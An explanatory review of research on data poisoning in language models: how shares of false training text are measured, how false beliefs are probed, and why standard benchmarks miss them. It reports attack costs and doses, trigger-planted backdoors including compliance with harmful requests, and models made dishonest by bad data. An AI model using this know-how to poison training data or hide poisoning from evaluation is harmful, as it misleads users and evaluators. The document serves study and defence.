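# How small fractions of false claims in training data shift what language models believe

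## What does it mean for a language model to take on a false claim, and how is the dose measured?

Large language models get most of their factual content from their training text, some of which is false, including rumours, honest errors, deliberate misinformation and mistakes made by other language models. Researchers in a small field study how much false text it takes before a model starts to give the false version of a claim, and whether ordinary tests would reveal the change. They mostly use small and medium-sized models, because each experiment requires training the same model several times on different mixtures of true and false statements.

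*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions about popular misconceptions. It calls wrong answers "imitative falsehoods" when the text a model learned from makes them likely. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models generally did worst, as one would expect if models that imitate human text more closely also repeat more human mistakes. Later researchers inserted false claims into the training data themselves, because nobody knows exactly how often a model trained on open-web text has been exposed to a given claim.

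### How a model learns a fact from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable in that context. Training does not check whether a sentence is true. Training on a sentence that gives the atomic number of gold as 78 raises the probability of "78" after similar wording, just as training on a correct sentence raises the probability of "79".

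Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, runs the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant through instruction tuning (training on example requests and good replies) and preference training (which favours the replies that people rate more highly). Developers can also use continued pretraining, which trains a finished model on new documents with the same next-token objective as pretraining, for instance to add recent events. Many experiments on false claims use continued pretraining because it costs far less than starting from scratch.

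Recall of a fact generally improves with repetition. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed paraphrases of these facts into pretraining text and later tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Without any paraphrases, the models scored at about chance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, so the first repetitions added much more than the later ones. A curve that plots the size of an effect (here, accuracy) against the amount of exposure is called a dose-response curve. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also treats recall of true facts as a function of how many times they appeared in a model's training data, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025)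 reports that models are more likely to recall a fact correctly if it is frequent in a real corpus.

The number of times a model meets a fact only loosely predicts whether it learns that fact. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a small model trained on synthetic data first learned which answers were common overall, then stalled, and only afterwards learned which answer belonged to which individual. The stall lasted longer when there were more individuals to learn about. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier work in which each encounter with an invented fact produced a small gain in knowledge that decayed unless the fact came up again. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model forgot 5.2% of the facts it had met more than a thousand times within a stretch of training, while it learned 8% of those it had met ten times or fewer. A count of false documents therefore leaves out when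 in training they arrived and what came after them.

### Three ways to count the dose

Researchers measure the dose of a falsehood in three ways. The corpus share is the number of false tokens divided by all training tokens. The claim share is the number of false training statements about a claim divided by all training statements about it. The exposure count is the number of training documents or statements that assert the falsehood.

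The three measures of dose can have very different values for the same corpus. In a hypothetical corpus of 100 billion tokens, 10,000 documents each give the atomic number of gold once. Of these, 2,000 give it incorrectly as 78, and 8,000 give the correct number, 79. If each false document is 500 tokens long, together they contain 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. They make up 20% of the documents on the claim, and the exposure count is 2,000.

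The three measures respond differently when the surroundings change and the false documents stay the same:

| Corpus | True documents on the claim | Corpus share | Claim share | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 8,000 | 0.001% | 20% | 2,000 |
| 200 billion tokens | 8,000 | 0.0005% | 20% | 2,000 |
| 200 billion tokens | 16,000 | 0.0005% | 11% | 2,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2,000 | 0.001% | 50% | 2,000 |

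If the claim were about an obscure topic with only 2,000 correct documents, one author could accurately report the dose as 0.001% of the training set and another could report it as 50% of the documents on that topic.

Published experiments use all three units. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and gave the dose as a corpus share, usually 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. An experiment on medical misinformation published in 2025 also counted tokens. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, set a "poison ratio" of 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%, which is a claim share. They continued pretraining on a corpus that contained only statements about the chosen facts, so at a ratio of 50% about half of the new text was false, far more than one would expect in a web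 crawl. Their ratio also leaves out the unknown number of correct statements in the models' original pretraining data.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measures dose as the number of false statements per fact. One of its standard doses is 1,000 statements that name the wrong capital for a country. In the runs on the smaller models, the corpus kept 465 correct statements about each of the 11 target countries, so 1,000 of the 1,465 statements, or 68%, were false. False text made up about 35% of all tokens. The models also went through the corpus three times, so a dose of 1,000 meant 3,000 presentations. The experiment is still informative, but its dose is a far larger share of the training data than a thousand web pages among billions.

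Two practical problems remain even after conversion. First, exposures are not interchangeable. In the English–Arabic model of Gaber and colleagues, a document in one language was worth only 0.9% as much as a native one for answering questions in the other (5.9% in a larger model), so adding up false documents in several languages would overstate the dose for each language. Second, the claim share requires a count of true statements, which researchers can only approximate in a real corpus, for example by counting the passages in which the subject and the answer occur together, as *LMEnt* does.

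### How to tell that a model has adopted the claim

The usual test is a direct probe, which asks for the altered fact itself. It often involves no writing by the model at all. The researcher takes a question with a true and a false answer, reads off the probability that the model assigns to each, and computes

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer).

A positive value means that the model favours the truth, a negative value that it favours the falsehood, and zero that it gives both the same probability. For example, if a model gives "79" a probability of 0.20 and "78" a probability of 0.50 after the words "The atomic number of gold is", the natural logarithms are −1.61 and −0.69. The difference is −0.92, so this model favours the false answer. Churina and colleagues call such a preference the model's "belief", but the word is shorthand, because the measure doesn't test whether the model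 would also use the false claim in reasoning that never mentions it.

The size of the difference matters as well as its sign. In the smallest model that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals, the difference for some facts still had the correct sign after 500 false statements about each, so a pass-or-fail score would have recorded no change. But the margin in favour of the truth for those facts had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token.

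When an answer has more than one token, its score depends on how the tokens' log-probabilities are combined. Churina and colleagues add them up, which favours short answers because each extra token can only lower the sum. Tian and Rizoiu take the average per token in their direct probes. The choice can change which answer scores higher. For example, if the true answer is a single token with a log-probability of −2 and the false answer is three tokens at −1 each, the true answer has the higher sum (−2 against −3), but the false answer has the higher average (−1 against −2). Most answers in *Layer of Truth* are single tokens, so the effect there is probably small.

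A more serious difficulty is that the preference can disagree with what the model writes when it answers freely, because it compares only two fixed strings. If "79" has a probability of 0.02 and "78" has 0.01, the score is +0.69 in favour of the truth, but 97% of the probability lies elsewhere, and some of it may lead to sentences such as "Gold has 78 protons". Tian and Rizoiu found such cases when they gave three models 128 false statements about each of 12 capitals. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the false capital in 17 answers, and in ten of them the true capital had the higher likelihood score. The same thing happened five times with Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and once with Alibaba's Qwen model. No model wrote the true capital while giving the false one a higher score. Each result comes from a single training run, so the direction of the disagreement is more reliable than the exact counts.

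Free answers are also an imperfect measure, because the result depends on the prompt and the scoring rule. When the question asked Llama for a city and the scoring rule accepted only the bare name, the model was scored as giving the false capital on 1 of 12 questions. Under a looser rule that also accepted full statements, the same responses scored 6 of 12, and a prompt that asked for one factual sentence produced 11 of 12. Models trained only on true statements can also give odd answers. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's comparisons, such models ranked the right capital higher in 64 of 66 cases, but only 15 of their 66 written answers began with it, and 39 began with a remark about some other country.

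Likelihoods can also shift well before written answers do. In another of their runs, 999 false rows spread over all the target countries raised the probability of the false answer's first token from under 1% to about 13%, but the model still wrote no false capitals on 55 prompts. The likelihood preference is more sensitive to small doses, while written answers are closer to what a user would see, so a study that reports only one of them should say which.

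### Why the comparison needs a matched control

Further training changes a model even when every added statement is true. The model can lose older knowledge, drift towards the style of the new documents or stop following instructions. Researchers who only compare a model before and after training on false claims will attribute all of these changes to the false claims. They also need a matched control, a second copy of the model trained in the same way on the same amount of text, with true statements in place of the false ones.

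Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals show how much a control trained on true statements can matter. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that named Madrid as the capital of Spain and another on documents that named Beijing, then tested general knowledge on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The untouched model scored 77.35%, the copy trained on the false claim 72.97%, and the copy trained on the true one 73.28%. Nearly all of the 4.4-point loss after false training therefore also appeared after true training, and the remaining 0.3 points could be chance. In a different experiment, a Llama model trained only on true capitals answered every direct question correctly but responded to all 768 simple A-or-B questions with the same passage of text. Without that control, the failures of the falsely trained model would have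 looked like damage from false claims.

The same subtraction applies to the preference score. Suppose the model in the gold example scores −0.92 after false training, and its matched control gives "79" a probability of 0.72 and "78" a probability of 0.02, which is a score of +3.58. The false statements then lowered the score by 4.50. Adoption means this difference between the two copies, so a model that already gave the wrong atomic number before the further training has not adopted anything from the new text.

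Some studies use a simpler baseline, the same model before training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) has the model choose among six candidate replies by average log-likelihood per token, without generating text, and subtracts the choices it made before training. This removes the model's initial preferences, but on its own it cannot remove changes that any further training would have caused.

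A single control is not enough, because controls vary too. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with other random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), one truthfully trained copy fell to 61.07% on MMLU, and its falsely trained counterpart scored 10.4 points higher. This gap doesn't show that training on false capitals improves general knowledge. For their main tests on decisions, they therefore trained a second truthful copy with a different seed and measured how often the two truthful models disagreed.

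### False claims with and without triggers

Much of the evidence that people cite on small doses comes from experiments that plant behaviours rather than false claims. Typically, the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted three such behaviours: outputting gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and complying with harmful requests. Their fourth experiment needed no trigger. It taught models to favour one product over another, or to give wrong answers to factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and the effect reached anyone who asked about the topic.

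The false comparisons still had a measurable effect after post-training when they made up 0.1% of the corpus. The 0.001% figure applies only to the gibberish behaviour, though readers often associate it with misinformation. Zhang and colleagues lowered the dose only for gibberish because it was the most potent of the four behaviours and each pretraining run is expensive.

Trigger phrases and false claims probably also need different doses because they face different amounts of competition in the corpus. Nearly every document that contains a rare trigger phrase pairs it with the same response, so its claim share is close to 100% even when there are few such documents. A false statement about gold competes with every correct page on gold. A falsehood about an obscure subject falls in between because few true documents contradict it, so the trigger experiments may be a better guide to it than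 to falsehoods about well-known facts.

The 0.1% figure for false comparisons covers 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs together. If each model received all 100 in equal amounts, each false claim accounted for about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, the same share as in the hypothetical example of the gold documents.

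## What happened when medical misinformation was mixed into a pretraining corpus?

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack in which someone plants false medical text on the open web before a developer collects it for training. They pretrained language models on The Pile, a widely used public text collection, after replacing a small part of it with false medical articles. Medical experts then checked what the models wrote. Replacing even 0.001% of the training tokens raised the rate of harmful text, though the altered models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

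### Medical text in The Pile

The researchers first measured how much The Pile contains about medicine. They searched it for 60 concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they found more than 14 million mentions, and about 4.5% of all documents contained at least one. That is an average of about 233,000 mentions per concept, but Alber and colleagues found that common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest.

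They also sorted the 22 subsets of The Pile by whether strangers could have added text to them when the data was collected. They labelled seven "vulnerable": Common Crawl (raw pages from the open web), OpenWebText, GitHub, HackerNews, StackExchange, OpenSubtitles and YouTube subtitles. They called the other 15 "stable", including the two subsets from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research.

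Some of these decisions were close. Wikipedia counts as stable because its volunteers remove most vandalism, although the researchers acknowledge that a well-timed edit to a little-read article could survive. A stable source can still be inaccurate. Project Gutenberg counts as stable because nobody can alter a book printed before 1919, but some of those books contain outdated medicine.

Most of the medical mentions in The Pile came from its two PubMed subsets, with a smaller but still significant number from Common Crawl. The Pile therefore contains a lot of vetted medical text to counter false articles. A corpus taken only from the web would probably contain less of it.

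### The main experiment

In each field, the researchers attacked some concepts and kept the others as controls. They had a language model write 5,000 false articles for each attacked concept, or 50,000 per field, which implies ten attacked and ten control concepts in each field. The articles averaged 600 tokens and imitated research papers that contradict accepted practice. NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team is based, described one example, a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

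They then trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on unaltered text as a baseline and six on text that included false articles. The six appear to cover each of the three fields at two doses, with false articles making up 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens. Every model trained for 30,000 steps of about a million tokens, or 31.4 billion tokens in total. That is about 24 tokens per parameter, slightly above the usual rule of thumb of 20.

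Even the 0.5% dose comes to about 157 million false tokens over the whole run. The 50,000 articles for a field contain only about 30 million tokens, so the model must have gone through each article about five times on average, and about ten times at the 1% dose. This is equivalent to reading about 26,000 false articles on each attacked concept at the 0.5% dose and 52,000 at the 1% dose.

The 0.5% and 1% doses are shares of all training tokens, though TechSpot describes them as shares of the relevant information on a topic. Half a percent of 233,000 mentions would be about 1,200 mentions per concept, whereas the experiment used the equivalent of 26,000 complete articles.

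To test the models, the researchers gave them the beginning of a sentence to complete. Each prompt was a name for a concept, picked at random from its synonyms, followed by "is", "symptoms", "risks", "treatment" or "diagnosis". The model had to add at least 30 tokens. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, at 0.7, so the same prompt could produce different answers.

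The experts reviewed 5,400 passages from the altered models, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news report reposted on a blog. An even split would give 900 passages per model. With that many and a harm rate near 10%, sampling noise alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three percentage points between two models.

Even at the 0.5% dose, the altered models generated more harmful text than the baseline. Some generated text denying that covid-19 vaccines or antidepressants work. Others generated claims that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, can also treat asthma. This advice is dangerous because drugs of its class can narrow the airways.

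The altered models also produced more harmful text than the baseline about the control concepts, which had not been attacked. This surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that an article about one condition also mentions other drugs and diseases, so some of the false statements were about the control concepts. The models may also have learned something general about medical text, for instance that passages written like research papers often recommend the opposite of normal practice.

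A third possible explanation is that the added articles changed the model's style as well as its facts, and the experiment cannot separate this from the other two. A model trained on many short, confident pseudo-studies may make more confident medical claims, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters gets many such claims wrong. The baseline is not a matched control because its training data had ordinary text from The Pile in place of the false articles, not accurate articles on the same concepts.

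The study also had only one baseline, so it did not measure how much two clean models would differ from each other. Tian and Rizoiu found that this difference can be large. An unusually good or bad baseline would shift the comparison for every altered model, on both attacked and control concepts.

### The lowest dose

After the main experiment, the researchers used false articles about vaccines to look for the smallest share of misinformation that still had an effect. They did not find a share too small to matter. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, another reposted news report, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when the false articles made up 0.01% of the corpus, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%.

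The other widely quoted result for 0.001% is a 4.8% increase in harmful responses. According to a passage of the paper quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. The result therefore comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 104.7 billion tokens, since the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on only 31.4 billion. Alber and colleagues also report that 0.001% in the 4-billion-parameter model was the smallest dose that significantly raised the rate of harmful responses. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives the P value as 0.03836.

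The 7% figure is the proportion of a model's answers that were harmful, including those a clean model would also have given, while the 4.8% figure is the increase over the baseline. Neither TechSpot nor Kowatek gives a baseline or the size of the model for the 7% figure, so it doesn't show how many of those answers the false articles caused.

The "4.8% increase" probably means 4.8 percentage points, because the P value makes an increase of 4.8% over the baseline rate implausible. If about 7% of answers were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would be a third of a percentage point, and the reviewers would have needed more than 30,000 passages from each model to detect it. A rise of 4.8 percentage points from a baseline between 2% and 5% would give the published P value with about 110 to 250 passages per model, which fits the researchers' description of reviewing "hundreds of passages".

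On this reading, the best-known result in the field rests on about ten extra harmful passages out of 200. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about zero to about ten percentage points. The effect is probably real, since higher doses also raised the harm rate, but its size at 0.001% is very uncertain.

The level of harm also depends on the prompts. These were ordinary sentence openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "may cause", although the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes them as adversarial.

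Seven of the ten vaccine templates were about symptoms, risks, side effects or safety, which makes a model more likely to write about dangers. The baseline model received the same prompts, so the comparison is still fair, but the 7% is not an estimate of how often such a model would give harmful answers to everyday questions about vaccines.

### From a share of the corpus to a share of the topic

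In this experiment, one million tokens came to 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each, and the researchers put the cost of generating them at US$5. They estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. This estimate keeps the corpus share at 0.001% and multiplies the number of articles by 20, so it assumes that the effect depends on the share rather than the count. The team altered only its own models. LLaMA 2 appears only in this estimate, although NYU Langone writes that the team injected false text into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

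The search of The Pile gives a rough idea of how much of the text on a topic was false. The table below compares the false articles on each topic with 233,000 true mentions, the average for the 60 concepts. It counts each reading of an article as one false mention.

| Model and topic | Corpus share | False tokens | False articles read per topic | Share of mentions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
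| 1.3 billion parameters, one attacked concept | 1% (all ten concepts) | 314 million | 52,000 | 18% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, one attacked concept | 0.5% (all ten concepts) | 157 million | 26,000 | 10% |
| 4 billion parameters, vaccines | 0.001% | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.9% |

Even if vaccines were only an average topic, the false share of vaccine mentions would be over 800 times the false share of the whole corpus. The real figures for the smaller models are probably higher than those in the table, because their 31.4 billion training tokens are only a fraction of The Pile and would have included only a fraction of the true mentions. The figures would be even higher for a rarely mentioned drug.

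A share of mentions is still not a claim share, because most mentions of a drug don't bear on any particular claim. A page that gives the usual dose of metoprolol does not contradict the false claim that the drug treats asthma. If only one in 100 of the 233,000 true mentions bore on that claim, there would be 2,000 false statements about it and 2,330 true ones, a claim share of 46%.

This calculation assumes that all 2,000 articles make the same false claim. The researchers generated the articles separately, so they probably made many different claims. If the articles were divided evenly among 20 claims, each claim would have 100 false statements against 2,330 true ones, or 4%. The reviewers counted harmful passages of any kind and did not test whether a model preferred a particular false statement to the true one. The study therefore shows that false articles made the models' medical writing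 more harmful, but not how many times a single false claim must be repeated before a model prefers it to the true one.

### Attempts to repair the models

The researchers tried three common remedies on the larger model, and none significantly reduced the rate of harmful text. They tested two of these on the version with the 0.001% dose. The first was an instruction before every prompt to follow the best evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful responses. The second was retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the closest match to the prompt. The search covered 23.5 million PubMed abstracts but returned only nine different ones.

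The third remedy was further training on correct material. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model whose original training data was 0.1% false, a hundred times the lowest share tested. They trained it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, repeating the full set ten times.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. As Alber and colleagues acknowledge, the models had no instruction tuning, so they had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of an added document. The tests could also have missed a useful improvement. With 200 passages per condition, a remedy that cut the harm rate from 7% to 3.5% would fail to reach the usual 5% significance level about half the time. In the study, only checking the models' finished text against a database of medical relationships helped, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

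### How far the result carries

Carew considers the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The Pile contains an unusually large share of medical text, so the same number of false articles could have a larger effect in a corpus with less accurate medical text, and a smaller effect in one with more.

The models were also small and had no post-training. A larger model may remember a false statement after fewer repetitions, but it may also have learned the correct version more firmly. We can't tell which effect matters more from this study, because its two model sizes were trained with different doses. Post-training might remove some of the harm, although the false comparisons of Zhang and colleagues persisted through it at a dose a hundred times higher.

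The false text was also especially damaging because it was written to mislead, it looked like research, and every article opposed accepted practice. Errors in ordinary web pages, or accidental mistakes in a synthetic corpus, would often be less persuasive and would not all push in the same direction. The 0.001% result is therefore better evidence about a deliberate campaign on one subject than about the effect of the same amount of scattered error.

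### False medical data in fine-tuning

Developers also adapt finished models to medical work by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers three clinical tasks and reports that harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned fine-tuning examples rose. The pretraining study found an effect in the same direction, but percentages of a pretraining corpus and of a fine-tuning set are very different in scale.

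Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and half of them are false. The false half contains 2.5 million tokens, which would make up 0.0025% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, close to the lowest dose that Alber and colleagues tested. A fine-tuning set that is 50% false can therefore contain about as much false text as a pretraining corpus that is almost entirely clean. However, the fine-tuning text comes at the end of training, with little correct text between the false examples, so the same number of false tokens may not have the same effect.

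*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), a case study on breast cancer, discusses earlier work in which a small number of poisoned examples changed how a model responded. It also discusses PoisonGPT, an existing model whose weights were edited directly to make it spread misinformation. PoisonGPT shows that a falsehood can be planted in a model, but not how much false training text that would take.

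Fine-tuning on false examples may also change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. Hu Xuhao, Wang Peng and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that 1% bad data was enough to make models dishonest, according to *上海人工智能实验室重磅发现* (2026), a Chinese news digest from Sina. A dishonest model may be more willing to give answers it would otherwise treat as false without having adopted any particular false claim. The harm that Alber and colleagues saw on their control concepts could reflect either dishonesty or new false beliefs, and counting harmful passages cannot show which.

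## Why did standard benchmarks miss the harm?

Alber and colleagues gave their altered medical models seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. The altered models scored about as well as clean ones, although clinicians judged more of their writing harmful. The seven benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a story passage | 5,153 |
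| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 10,042 |
| MedQA | Answer questions from medical licensing exams | 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question with yes, no or maybe, using an abstract | 500 |
| MedMCQA | Answer questions from Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions | 272 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | Answer multiple-choice questions | 265 |

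LAMBADA and HellaSwag do not test medical knowledge. PubMedQA does, but the model can find the answer in the abstract instead of recalling it. Only the other four benchmarks, which are exams with 5,993 questions in total, depend on what the model learned about medicine in training.

Language models often favour a multiple-choice option because of its position in the list, so the researchers scored the exams by putting the options in every possible order and averaging the probability that the model gave to each one. This removes the position bias, but it doesn't add questions on the topics they had attacked.

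### How a few altered claims disappear in a score

Exam benchmarks have few questions on each topic. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions on more than 2,000 healthcare topics, or about two per topic. Ten attacked concepts would account for about 20 questions, or 0.5% of the exam, and only some of those would test facts that the false articles got wrong.

If false training text affects the answers to five questions on a 10,000-question benchmark, the score can drop by at most 0.05 percentage points, for example from 75.00% to 74.95%. This happens when the clean model gets all five right and the altered model gets all five wrong. The sampling error of a 75% score on 10,000 questions is about 0.43 points, more than eight times the largest possible drop.

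Multiple choice also makes it easier to give the right answer, because that answer is among the options. A question might ask which of four drugs, including metoprolol, lowers blood pressure. A model that has learned the false claim that metoprolol treats asthma can still answer correctly, because that claim does not contradict the fact that metoprolol lowers blood pressure.

A model can even pass a test question about the altered fact. In a side experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, a model with 1.5 billion parameters named the false capital on all 55 prompts that asked it to complete an answer. Yet it chose the true capital on 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions and rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. The training was unusually forceful because it removed the true statements and adjusted the model only on the answer words. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds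 of test can give different results, but not how often they would.

Small models may also know too few of the answers for an attack to lower their scores much. A model of 1.3 billion parameters with no post-training probably scores only slightly above the 25% that guessing would give on a four-option exam. If it scores 30%, and guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, then it knows about 7% of the answers. Before the attack, it would have known the answers to one or two of 20 questions on the attacked concepts.

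The same pattern appeared in a study that used no false training text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) inserted false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested this on a set of 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

### MMLU with a truthful control

Tian and Rizoiu ran the clearest test of what a benchmark detects. Alongside the experiment on Spain's capital, they trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on documents about the position of the spleen, which is on the left side of the body. They again tested the model on all 14,042 MMLU questions.

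For the spleen, the researchers wrote 1,800 documents in two versions. The true version placed the organ on the left, and the false version placed it on the right, with the neighbouring ribs and kidney changed to match. Both gave the same description of what the spleen does. The two training sets had the same number of tokens, and each contained the words "left" and "right" 1,979 times. Both sets also included the same 1,200 documents that never mention the spleen.

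On all 12 direct probes of the spleen's position, the truthful copy favoured the correct answer and the falsely trained copy favoured the wrong one. The falsely trained copy still answered three probes about the spleen's function correctly.

| Altered subject | Untouched model | Trained on true claim | Trained on false claim | False copy against untouched model | False copy against truthful copy |
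|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% | −4.39 points | −0.31 points |
| Position of the spleen | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% | −8.01 points | −0.21 points |

The spleen result matches the one for capitals. The truthful copy lost almost as much as the false one, and over 90% of the drop in each case came from the further training itself.

On the anatomy questions, the model trained on false claims about the spleen and the truthful copy scored almost the same, with 85 and 84 of 135 correct. The untouched model answered 106 correctly, so a comparison with it alone could make it look as if the false anatomy had caused the drop. Scores in abstract algebra and elementary mathematics also fell by at least ten points after both kinds of false training, though neither subject involves capitals or organs.

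The remaining difference of 0.21 points for the spleen is also within the range of chance. The truthful spleen copy got 232 questions right that the false copy got wrong, and the false copy got 202 right that the truthful copy got wrong. The net loss of 30 questions is below the roughly 41 needed to distinguish it from chance. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and only two ask where it is. All three models answered those two correctly, even though the false copy had failed every direct probe. If it had missed all six, its score would have fallen by a further 0.04 points.

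The benchmark score therefore fell even when the model had learned nothing false, and learning false claims barely lowered it further. A stable or falling score is not good evidence of whether a model has adopted a particular false claim.

The size of the gap also depends on how one scores the test. Tian and Rizoiu scored the two capital models in several ways:

| Scoring method | False copy minus truthful copy |
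|---|---|
| Standard order of options, no examples in the prompt | −0.31 points |
| Average accuracy over rotated orders of the options | +0.48 points |
| Probabilities averaged over the rotations before the model's choice | −2.45 points |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | −1.16 points |

The third method is the closest to the one that Alber and colleagues used. The fourth shows that a truthful control can reveal a hidden loss as well as show that an apparent loss has another cause. With five examples in the prompt, the untouched model scored 72.07% and the falsely trained one 72.08%, so the false training seemed to have no effect, but the truthful copy scored 73.24%. These results come from one pair of models, and the researchers ran the last test after seeing the standard result. Since one weak truthful copy produced a gap of 10.4 points in a repeat run, a difference of one or two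 points is too small to attribute to the false claim.

### A study in which a benchmark did fall

By contrast, Churina and colleagues found that their models did much worse on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, after continued pretraining on mixtures of true and false statements about 52 facts. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.529 to between 0.367 and 0.408, averaged over the checkpoints saved during training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.579 to between 0.309 and 0.365. Scores on TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF, a set of paired replies in which people have marked the better one, mostly stayed stable. On a logic test, the larger model's score rose from 0.472 to between 0.733 and 0.814.

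The fall on HellaSwag seems to come mostly from the training itself, although Churina and colleagues attribute it to the false statements. They trained a 3-billion-parameter control model for the same length of time on text with no false statements, and its score had fallen by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints. Models of the same size trained on text with false statements were 0.17 to 0.18 below the starting score at their worst checkpoints. The control declined more slowly at first, so the false text may have sped up the loss.

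The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.265 when 10% of the statements were false, but only 0.214 when all of them were. If false statements caused the fall, more of them should have done more damage, so this result also suggests a different cause. However, there was no truthful control at this size.

In the medical study, Alber and colleagues also tested their models on HellaSwag, and the altered models scored about as well as the clean ones. Differences in how narrow the training text was could explain why the two studies' results differ. Alber and colleagues replaced at most 1% of a huge and varied corpus, while Churina and colleagues trained only on short passages about a few dozen facts.

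The rise in logic scores deserves even less weight. Before training, the smaller model scored 0.860 on the same test and the larger one scored 0.472, which is odd for two models from the same family. After training, every version of both models averaged between 0.73 and 0.81. The simplest explanation is that something made the larger model's first score too low, such as answers in a format the scoring did not recognise. Churina and colleagues suggest that the false facts reduced interference with logical reasoning, but they did not test this directly. For the logic test, they cite the list of general-knowledge questions from which they took their facts, so it isn't clear which problems the models had to solve.

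The stable scores are also less reassuring than they look. The score of 0.487 on paired replies is close to chance, if the test counts how often the model prefers the better reply. The smaller model's TruthfulQA score began at 0.242, so it had little room to fall.

The paper's significance tests don't help settle any of this, because they treat the seven or eight checkpoints from one training run as separate experiments. This produces enormous values, such as t = −90.7 for one of the HellaSwag results. Churina and colleagues also report results from Garak, a tool that tests models with adversarial prompts. They describe a rise from 0.066 to 1.000 on one group of prompts as greater vulnerability, but they label the same numbers as pass rates in their full table, which would mean that the model had become more resistant.

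Their evidence that models adopt false facts is much stronger than their evidence about general ability. The benchmark results, like Tian and Rizoiu's, are best read as evidence that continued pretraining on a narrow corpus harms unrelated skills and that the false content adds little harm that these tests can measure.

### What does detect the damage

The clinicians in the medical study reviewed free text without knowing which model had written it. Reviewing free text catches errors that nobody thought to ask about, but it is slow. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful passages from 2% to 3%, reviewers would need to read about 3,800 passages from each model.

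A direct probe takes much less work than clinical review. When asked about the spleen's position, the truthful copy favoured the left side by 7.93 (the difference in average log-probability per token), and the copy trained on false claims favoured the right side by 3.18. This one probe revealed a false belief that 14,042 benchmark questions had not detected. But the tester has to know which claim to test.

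Averaging probe results can also hide errors. In Churina and colleagues' study, when 10% of the statements about each fact were false, the 3-billion-parameter model still clearly preferred the truth on average, but it gave the false answer in 8% of its responses. Testers should therefore look at each claim separately.

Searching a model's answers for the false detail is less reliable. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts falsely claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other eight.

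### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

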